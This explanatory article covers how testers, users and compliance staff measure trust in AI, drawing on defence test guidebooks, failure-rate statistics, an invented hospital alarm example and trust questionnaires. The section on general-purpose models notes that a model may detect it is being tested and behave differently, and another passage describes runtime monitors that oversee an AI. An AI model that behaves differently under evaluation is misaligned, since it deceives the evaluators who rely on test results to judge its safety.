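# How testers, users and compliance staff measure trust in AI

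## What does each group mean when it says an AI system can be trusted?

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Organisations that build or buy such systems have to turn this attitude into something they can check, and three groups do most of the checking. Testers are the engineers and outside evaluators who measure how a system performs. Users are the people who work with it, such as pilots, nurses or soldiers. Compliance staff are the lawyers, policy reviewers and auditors who decide whether it complies with the laws, standards and policies that apply to it. When they say a system "can be trusted", testers may be referring to a test result, users to their habit of relying on it at work, and compliance staff to documents showing that it complies.

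*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes how the meaning of "trustworthy" at the Pentagon would depend on who defines it. Morgan Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group, expects that engineers and program managers would define it as technical assurance. Laboratory tests and independent verification would have to show that a system resists tampering and data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the examples a model learns from. If operators defined it, the measure would be adoption. Soldiers adopt equipment that is reliable, easy to use and able to work on a bad network, so the money would go into interfaces and field trials. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would define it as explainability, some form of human control over decisions, and the ability to work with allies'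 systems. Plummer thinks this last definition mostly ensures that somebody can take the blame.

This is an opinion piece, and Plummer offers no data on what the three groups believe. He argues that the operators' definition should be decisive, so he describes the other two groups as an opponent would. His account of the engineers is too narrow. In the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense's testing office asks test teams to look at calibrated trust and at how people and machines work together, as well as at a model's errors. But the office also writes that accountability for using a system is not a testing function. Testers describe what the system can do and where it fails, and a leader decides whether to use it. So the division of labour behind Plummer's three definitions is real, even if the people take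 a broader view than he suggests.

Aviation and medicine divide trust along similar lines. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), sorts AI trustworthiness into assurance, transparency, human oversight, and ethics with public acceptance, and warns authorities against treating these as separate checklists. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) lists what five groups need before they will trust a tool. Accuracy, transparency, privacy and fairness recur across the lists. Each group also has a need near the top of its list that no other group ranks as highly, such as fit with the clinical workflow for clinicians, system safety for regulators, and connection to other systems for developers. The other two groups are patients and hospital administrators, so dividing people into testers, users and compliance staff is a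 simplification.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and assurance

Part of the disagreement is over what "trust" means. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. One lasting definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery. They define trust as an attitude and distinguish it from reliance, which is what a person does, such as following the system's advice, handing it a task or leaving its output unchecked.

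Several steps lie between trusting a system and relying on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand. *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, describes how a radiologist may personally trust an AI tool but not use it until the hospital has formally validated it. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

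Researchers in this field mostly want appropriate reliance, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, rather than as much trust or reliance as possible. They call the corresponding attitude calibrated trust. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Lee and See give an old example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

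The Patriot air defence system shows how people can trust a system more than it deserves. According to Razin and Alexander, before the 2003 Iraq war the US Army had tested Patriot with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had time to look at the tracks and stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it. Razin and Alexander stress that many things went wrong at once. Still, a single overall level of trust in Patriot could not distinguish between stopping missiles, which was the source of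 the confidence, and leaving friendly aircraft alone, which is where the system failed.

Trustworthiness is how much trust a system deserves, and the official definition of it is not much help. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a set of slides for Pentagon testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) give the definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that they say the department now follows. NIST's definition of trust is close to Lee and See's. Its definition of trustworthiness comes from information security and concerns how far one can expect a system to keep information confidential, intact and available, so a tool could meet it and still give terrible advice.

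Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, offers something more usable. David Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what it is meant to do.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
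3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The third condition is the unusual one. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that, so the car is untrustworthy, however good its software. He also cites software for interpreting medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics raised costs without raising detection rates. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If Tate is right to include the third condition, testers cannot establish that a system is trustworthy without also testing how people use it.

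The people who must sign off on a system need enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in stated contexts. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have that confidence. How much they need depends on who they are and what is at stake, and the available evidence may not be enough to justify it. A system can therefore be trustworthy without being assured. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

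In 2020 Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that testing should build trust with the commander who deploys a system and with the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Tate replies that the commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on training, familiarity and interface design as well as test results. He also objects to talk of "building in" trust, because an engineer can design a system's features but not other people's attitudes to them.

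Razin and Alexander recommend a shared glossary as a starting point, but Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, are more pessimistic about agreeing on a vocabulary. They attribute the lack of a definition of "trustworthy AI" to conflicting worldviews: some people see trust as a matter of measurement, some as a social contract, some as a question of who holds power, and some as everyday checking. Their paper grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at one university, so it maps positions without showing how common each one is. For the three groups discussed here, the pessimistic view seems more accurate. A glossary can stop a commander and an operator from misunderstanding each other, but it can't settle whether the Pentagon should spend its next million dollars on a test laboratory or on field trials.

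### From an idea to a measure

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so each group has to operationalize it, which means choosing something observable to stand for it and a threshold that counts as meeting it. A school that wants "punctual" pupils might count late arrivals and set the limit at three a term. That count is easy to defend, but it doesn't show whether pupils who arrive on time stay awake during the lesson.

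Pomales and Charnetzki's slides contain an example of the first half of this process. They propose a trustworthiness metric made up of checklists about how a team developed its system. The checklists cover whether end users helped write the requirements, whether the requirements provide for logging the system's activity, and whether anyone has defined the limits of the hardware. Each answer leads to advice for the test plan. For example, if the team has defined hardware limits, testers should test up to them, and if it hasn't, they should push the hardware until it fails. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but the checklists mostly record what developers did and wrote down, which is quite different from the security definition a few slides earlier and from Tate's definition. They also produce recommendations rather than a pass or fail result, and a manager who saw only the words "trustworthiness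 metric" would not guess any of this.

Academic researchers have the same trouble. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics. Some of the papers used rating scales, and some counted how often people's answers agreed with the system's. Others reported technical scores or relied on documents such as model cards, which are short summaries of what a model is for and where it fails. The reviewers criticize researchers for confusing measures of people's trust with measures of a system's trustworthiness. They found no explicit step to verify or validate trustworthiness in 34 of the 43 papers. The sample covers only scholars at two conferences, so hospitals or armies may do better or worse.

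How much users appear to trust AI depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care clinicians, found that 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. The researchers interpreted the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The gap is weak evidence for that, because one question was about what would raise trust and the other was about how good the tools are. A hospital could report either percentage as its staff's "trust in AI".

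Compliance staff look for different evidence, because a rule usually requires a document or a feature. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that an explanation feature can satisfy a regulation and still be unintelligible or irrelevant to the people the system affects.

| Group | Decision it makes | Question it asks | Typical measure | Error it fears most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Whether the system passes its tests | Does it perform as specified, and where does it fail? | Error rates against a threshold | Passing a system with a serious fault they did not find |
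| Users | Whether to follow, check or ignore an output | Will this help me with the case in front of me? | Survey score, or how often they follow the system | Following a wrong output when it matters |
| Compliance staff | Whether to approve use | Does the evidence satisfy the rule, and who answers for the outcome? | A complete file of evidence | Approving a system that does harm, with no record to justify the approval |

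The fears in the last column are an inference from what each group has to answer for, not a survey result.

### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital is considering a tool that monitors patients' records and raises an alarm when it predicts that a patient will deteriorate. The hospital tries the tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorate. The tool raises an alarm for 400 of those 500, and for 1,600 patients who do not deteriorate.

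Testers could start work on the counts at once, calling each of those 1,600 alarms a false positive and each patient who deteriorated without an alarm a false negative. The nurses and doctors on the ward would ask how much work an alarm would add on a busy night, and whether it would tell them anything they had not already seen at the bedside. The hospital's compliance staff would want to know how the 10,000 patients came to be in the trial, which rules apply to the tool, and who signs the approval. The counts don't record whether anyone acted on an alarm, so they can't show whether Tate's third condition is met.

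## How do testers turn trust into a pass mark?

In the invented hospital's trial, the tool raised an alarm for 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated, or 80%. Whether 80% is good enough depends on choices that the testers should make before they see any results, because a tester who picks the pass mark afterwards can nearly always find one that the system meets. The choices come in a fairly natural order:

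1. State the operating conditions. The hospital might specify adult patients on general wards whose nurses record vital signs at least every four hours.
2. Derive a requirement that a test could show to be false. "Helps nurses spot sick patients" becomes "raises an alarm before a patient deteriorates", with a written definition of deterioration.
3. Choose a measure, such as the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool raises an alarm.
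4. Set a threshold and a confidence level, such as at least 75%, with 95% confidence.
5. Sample the conditions, by deciding which wards, seasons and kinds of patient the trial must include.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, and say where the tool did worse.

Real test plans are longer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists eight steps for test planning alone, from asking stakeholders what worries them to analysing the data.

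### Writing a requirement that a system can fail

The second step is hard because, according to the Department of Defense, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. Its example is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will omit anything added to the bench later. Or they may delete everything they can't specify, which leaves the designer with almost no requirements to work from. When a person operates the arm, the requirements can omit much of this detail because the operator will work it out.

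Testers who use human performance as a pass mark need to define which people and what kind of performance they mean. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense points out that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one, or whether it concerns peak performance, average performance or avoiding bad days. A hospital that asked for a tool "as good as an experienced nurse" would likewise have to decide which nurse to compare it with, and at what time of night.

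Some requirements start out as policy. The department's ethical principles require AI systems to be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, but the department concedes that good metrics for these principles don't yet exist. Testers can partly measure whether a system is governable by timing how long an operator takes to switch it off, but how to measure traceability is much less clear.

### Choosing what to count

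The hospital's counts support several measures, and they give very different impressions of the same tool.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct outputs, among all patients | 8,300 of 10,000 (83%) |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Alarms, among patients who deteriorated | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Precision | Patients who deteriorated, among all alarms | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
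| False positive rate | Alarms, among patients who did not deteriorate | 1,600 of 9,500 (17%) |

Accuracy is the least useful measure here. A tool that never raised an alarm would be right about the 9,500 patients who stayed well, so it would be 95% accurate, which is better than the real tool. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless.

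Improving either recall or precision tends to worsen the other. The department describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. They penalise missed attacks heavily in training, so false alarms multiply and soldiers may end up with a detector they can't use. The hospital has a milder version of this problem, as its tool catches four in five of the patients who deteriorate but only one in five of its alarms is correct. A pass mark for recall alone would let through a tool that raised an alarm for every patient, so the hospital also needs a mark for precision or for the number of alarms per shift.

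Developers often combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. Suppose the hospital's tool has a stricter setting, at which it flags 350 of the 500 patients who deteriorate and raises 700 false alarms. The F1 score rises from 0.32 to 0.45, even though recall falls to 70% and 50 more patients deteriorate without an alarm. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a wasted trip to a bedside, which the F1 score doesn't measure. The department expects that a generic balanced score will almost never be the best training target, and thinks the wrong metric can do more harm than none.

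Even a well-chosen technical measure may not reflect what happens in use, so CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favours revising metrics as a project goes along. That makes sense during development, but testers need to stop revising before the final test, or the pass mark will drift towards whatever the system can do.

### The pass mark and the margin of error

The 500 patients who deteriorated are a sample, and another 500 would have given a slightly different result. The usual approximation for a 95% range around a proportion is

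$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed proportion and $n$ the number of cases. For 400 out of 500 it gives 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points, or roughly 76 to 84%. The whole range lies above the pass mark of 75%, so the tool passes on recall.

The trial had 10,000 patients, but only the 500 who deteriorated count towards recall. If 100 had deteriorated and the tool had flagged 80 of them, the observed recall would still be 80%, but the range would run from about 72 to 88%, so the testers couldn't rule out that the tool fell short.

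"95% confidence" means that if testers repeated the trial many times and worked out the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. The range accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the hospital ran the trial on its best-staffed wards, the calculation would give the same 76 to 84%, but that range could be badly wrong for the other wards.

Testers can't derive the 75% from statistics either. Whoever chose it accepted that the tool may miss one deteriorating patient in four. The Department of Defense writes that developers generally can't identify acceptable limits of error by themselves, and that checking the balance between precision and recall will usually mean talking to the people who will use the system. So the testers' most technical-looking number depends on a judgement by users, or by whoever is responsible for the outcome.

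### How many clean trials are enough?

Some failures are so serious that nobody would accept even one in a hundred trials. For these, testers want to show that the failure rate is below some small value, and they hope to see no failures during testing. They can work out how many trials they need with a short argument.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time. It gets through one trial with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a clean run to be unlikely for a system that bad. If they want confidence $C$, the chance of a clean run should be no more than $1-C$. Setting $(1-p)^n = 1-C$ and taking logarithms gives

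$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this comes to 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. A shortcut at 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

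Requiring a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A single failure also increases the number of trials needed. Testers who see one need about 4,740 trials in total to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Good systems often fail this test too. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as good as the requirement of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a system ten times better than the requirement would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A system that fails this kind of test may therefore still be good enough, but the testers haven't shown that it is.

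The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

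Companies got round this partly by driving a great deal and partly by counting events other than deaths. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of RAND's figure. That was enough because they counted crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are much more common than deaths. This is reasonable, but they then have to defend the assumption that a car with fewer injury crashes will also kill fewer people.

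### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent real use, and the system stays the same. All three requirements are hard to meet with AI systems.

Trials are not independent when they share a cause. Testers who run the tool 2,995 times on the same patient's record learn only about that patient. Asking a chatbot a thousand rewordings of one question creates a similar problem, because whatever causes a wrong answer to one version will probably cause wrong answers to most of the others. Testing successive versions of a product doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers usually train the new version on much of the old data, and it may repeat the old mistakes. If a system learns as it works, each trial can also change how it behaves in the next.

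Representative conditions are hard to arrange even for a system with a single job. The Department of Defense estimates that the weather, terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates an autonomous system might meet could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. People also find new uses for equipment. The department gives the hypothetical example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, built for a minor conflict and then sent into a major one where the enemy jams the signal. A model's performance also gets worse as the world changes, even if the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. Testers can watch for drift by comparing recent inputs with the data from the original test, if the system was designed to record its inputs.

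For general-purpose models, it isn't clear what test conditions should represent, because people use these models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. The Department of Defense mentions that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given task. They can't draw a random sample of its uses because no list of those uses exists.

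The third assumption is that the system in use is the same one that passed the test. The Department of Defense calls test results a snapshot when a system keeps learning. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could be sensible or could keep it off every dirt road. A system that keeps learning can also lose what it learned about rare but very important situations, because they don't come up in everyday use.

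Ordinary software updates cause the same problem. Strictly, 2,995 trials without a failure count only for the version tested, and a new version starts again at zero. An organisation that updates its software every week can't repeat them all each time, so testers automatically rerun a set of old tests, add new ones for whatever has changed, and argue that the rest of the evidence still applies. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons takes roughly this approach, with checks after each change that critical safety features have not got worse. The argument may be sound, but it is an engineering judgement about what the update could have affected, and the 95% confidence doesn't carry over to the new version.

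Testers can also plot failures over successive versions and project when a system will be good enough. The department recommends these growth curves but says most of the models behind them don't account for changes in the environment. So steady improvement on the test range may predict little about how the system will perform during its first winter in the field.

### Averages and worst cases

Since testers can't try everything, they normally test a spread of conditions and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. This works well for aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, according to the Department of Defense, no theory predicts where behaviour will change abruptly. A tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and failures may be scattered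 through normal operating conditions rather than concentrated at the extremes. Standard test designs therefore tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

The department's answer is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A statistical sample can give the average. For the worst case, testers search for failures, usually in simulation, using the result of each test to choose the next one. The two kinds of result shouldn't be mixed. If a search finds 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean the failure rate in normal use is 10%, because the testers were looking for failures. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either.

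The hospital's 80% could also hide poor performance on one ward. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients who deteriorated were on a kidney ward, and the tool flagged only 25 of them. If it flagged 375 of the other 450, the overall figure would still be 80%. With only 50 patients, the 95% range for the kidney ward is wide, from about 36% to 64%, but all of it is below the pass mark. Whether the tool passes depends on whether the requirement applies to the hospital as a whole or to every ward, and the testers should have settled that in the second step.

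Cost also affects which conditions testers sample. Simulations can cover huge numbers of situations because they simplify them, while realistic trials are accurate but slow and expensive. The Department of Defense advises testers to alternate between running large batches of cheap tests on single components and using the results to choose a few informative conditions for realistic trials. Testers then check whether the two sets of results agree. If they don't, the simulation is probably wrong, and the testers fix it and rerun the batch. The department also tells testers not to spend realistic trials on conditions where they already know the system will succeed or fail. This is a good way to learn about a system, but it makes the realistic trials deliberately unrepresentative, so testers can't simply put them into the clean-trials formula.

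Two techniques could reduce the amount of testing. One is mathematical proof that a model can never produce certain outputs. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. A network that size is useful for some safety-critical jobs but is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. The other technique is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the AI while it works and switches to a simpler, more dependable backup when the situation looks unfamiliar. The department is willing to accept weaker evidence about the AI itself if the monitor has been validated. Testers must then show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the handover works and that the backup can do the job. This is often easier than testing the AI alone, because a monitor can be much simpler than the model. If the backup is a person,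 the tests must also cover that person's attention and fatigue.

### Developmental and operational testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes how military testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and the contract while engineers are still designing it. Operational testing checks whether the system can accomplish a mission in realistic conditions when operated by the kind of people who will use it. Traditionally, operational testing starts after developmental testing has finished, and a system that fails goes back to developmental testing.

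In the hospital, running the tool on old records would be developmental testing. Using it on a ward at night, with the usual staff and interruptions, would be operational testing. Although the hospital's trial involved real patients, its counts are closer to developmental testing because they cover only the tool's outputs, not what the staff did about them. Testing the person and the machine together is a separate subject.

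Before a military system moves from one stage to the next, reviewers look at the results of developmental testing. For AI, the Department of Defense expects them to pay particular attention to unpredicted behaviour and to large changes in performance after small changes in test conditions. They will also want evidence that operators can notice unwanted behaviour and stop it promptly. No single pass mark covers all of this, because a system could meet every numerical threshold and still be held back over one unexplained behaviour.

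According to the National Academies, the two-stage arrangement worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. Deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data, so developers have to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting them. Each retraining reopens questions that developmental testing was supposed to settle. The Pentagon still has separate rules for operational testing of AI, set out in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). But its 2025 guidebooks describe testing as a continuum, in which users try early versions and testers keep working after the system enters service.

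A drawback of the continuum is that testers who help shape a system from the start are less independent of it. Developers who know the test can also tailor the system to it. The guidebook on autonomous systems quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One protection is to withhold some test data from the developers, and the Department of Defense expects its testers to insist on controlling that data.

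A single pass or fail also fits a continuum less well. The Department of Defense describes task-based certification, in which a system is approved for one task at a time, much as a person in training earns one qualification at a time. A driverless truck might first get approval for marked roads in daylight, and later for tracks and for night driving. The clean-trials formula still applies to each task, but each set of conditions is smaller, so testers have a better chance of covering it.

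### Checking how a team built the system

Recall, precision and failure rates measure how a system behaves. Testers can also measure process, meaning what the developers did and wrote down. Pomales and Charnetzki propose a trustworthiness metric that does this. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their checklist for requirements has 14 items, which the test lead goes through with the program's manager before the team settles its test strategy.

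None of the 14 items measures whether the system's outputs are correct. A team could satisfy them all and still build a tool that misses half the patients who deteriorate. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilots. Until someone shows that systems that satisfy more of the items fail less often, it would be safer to call the checklist a test-planning aid than a metric of trustworthiness.

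Process evidence is still useful, because behaviour can be impossible to interpret without it. Suppose the company that sells the hospital's tool had adjusted it using the same 10,000 patient records. The 80% figure would then be nearly worthless, because the tool's training had already included the answers. The testers couldn't detect this from the counts. They would need a record of which data the company used for training and which it set aside. The Department of Defense adds that a system's performance history during development can indicate how it will perform in untested conditions, and so reduce the testing it needs.

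Access to this evidence depends partly on the contract. The department warns that in standard contract language, "data" may not include the data used to train a model, and "software" may not include the model itself. A buyer who finds this out after signing may have to test the system entirely from the outside.

### Pass marks for general-purpose models

In February 2025 the Department of Defense described the testing of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, as still in its infancy. Testing is difficult partly because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no single job from which to derive a requirement. Outside evaluators can instead start from particular harms. For example, they test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and are reassured if it can't.

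If a model fails at a dangerous task in 299 independent attempts, evaluators can use the clean-trials formula to say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But by the same formula, if a model succeeds 1% of the time, a person who can try 299 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A threshold for success per attempt therefore means little unless something also limits the number of attempts.

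A run of failed attempts is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than a run of successes is that a brake works. When a brake works 2,995 times in a row, the testers have seen it do what they care about. A model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions or too few tools, and a more patient evaluator might get better results. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. More trials of the same kind narrow the range around the measured success rate, but they don't help to tell these explanations apart.

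## How is users' trust measured, and does it match what they do?

A hospital can find out whether its nurses trust the alarm tool by asking them or by watching what they do when an alarm sounds. Most researchers ask, which is much cheaper. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires, and Razin and Alexander count more than 60 questionnaires for trust in machines. The two methods often give different answers, and neither shows on its own whether the nurses trust the tool as much as it deserves.

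### The Jian scale

The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, named after its first author, Jiun-Yin Jian. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Many researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

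In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built the scale from words that students related to trust or distrust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words in a long list were related to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Then 30 more students each judged the similarity of every pair of the 30 most relevant words, 435 pairs in all. The researchers used a computer to group similar words and wrote one statement for each group. For instance, "sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

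None of these people rated a system they had used. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and explained that it could be validated by letting people work with a system, making the system worse, and checking whether their ratings and their use of it fall together. A journal version came out in 2000. Expert reviewers for a database of scales at George Mason University say it is unclear whether anyone at the time tested the finished statements or only the words.

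McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, have since filled part of the gap. In two studies, 540 people each read a short story about an AI system that had treated its user well or badly. Scores on the scale differed clearly between the two. For a medical diagnosis app, the average score was 4.7 when the app had performed well and 2.7 when it had performed badly. Scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Statistical models that included the scores explained at least 70% of the variation in stated intentions.

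That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants had only read about the system and answered two sets of rather similar questions in a row. People who have just agreed that "I can trust the system" will probably also agree that "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions, and would like to see studies of actual behaviour.

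The scale also has a three-item version for researchers who need to ask repeatedly without interrupting the work. Respondents rate their confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. A nurse, for example, could answer these items at the end of every shift. The short version omits the statements about deception and integrity, so it would be a poor choice for finding out whether users suspect the vendor's motives.

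### One score or two?

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because the words some people rated as close to trust were nearly always the ones other people rated as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95 between the two sets of ratings. But this correlation only describes how people rated words. A nurse can find an alarm tool dependable and still be wary of it, even if "dependable" and "wary" have opposing meanings.

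To test whether one score is enough, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as the colour of the sky. The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together. A model with a single factor should have fitted well if all 12 answers reflected one attitude, but it missed all three of the researchers' benchmarks for fit. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust met two. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of the −1 expected of true opposites.

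This matters when somebody reports an average. A nurse who answers 6 to all 12 statements, because she finds the tool dependable but is also wary of it, gets an overall score of 4.3. A colleague who has no strong feelings and answers 4 throughout gets 4.0. A manager who sees only these scores would conclude that they feel much the same.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they can't rule out that the wording produced them, since all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive. They still consider the overall score usable. Reporting trust and distrust separately requires no extra questions, so it seems safer whichever explanation is right.

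The scale has other known faults. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that it skews answers towards the positive end. Its last statement, "I am familiar with the system", correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' data, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. Researchers also change the scale's wording. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use, which leaves it unclear whether the earlier validation still applies.

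Razin and Alexander divide questionnaires into single-factor ones, which can show whether a person trusts a system, and multi-factor ones, which can also show why and in what respects. One multi-factor scale in the 2021 guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* has 19 items and gives separate scores for things like the system's competence and the developers' intentions. Longer questionnaires give more information, but people get tired and answer carelessly.

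Even a validated score from 1 to 7 can't show whether trust is calibrated. If a nurse's average is 5 and a fifth of the tool's alarms are correct, nobody can say whether 5 is too high, because the two numbers have no common unit. The same guide describes a questionnaire about robots in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet certain criteria. The hospital could similarly ask nurses how many of the next ten alarms will be correct. The right answer is about two, so a nurse who says seven expects too much of the tool.

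### TOAST

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published a shorter questionnaire in 2020, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system helps me achieve my goals". In both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample, the answers fell into these two groups, and the scores predicted people's scores on related questionnaires. A hospital whose nurses gave high scores for performance but low ones for understanding would have a reason to pay for training.

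In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested online whether 294 people's trust scores matched their choices. Participants sorted pictures of full cartridges, which should go to soldiers, from empty casings, which should go to a warehouse. An automated assistant called Helper could do the sorting for them. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. After a round of single decisions, participants faced 15 blocks of four pictures. Before each block, they chose whether to sort by hand or leave it to Helper, knowing that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a mistake. They filled in the TOAST questionnaire three times during the experiment.

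On average, people with the poor Helper lost trust in it during the single decisions and sorted by hand more often than those with the good one. But across individuals, Porter and Fealing found practically no correlation between final TOAST scores and their measure of reliance (r = −0.03).

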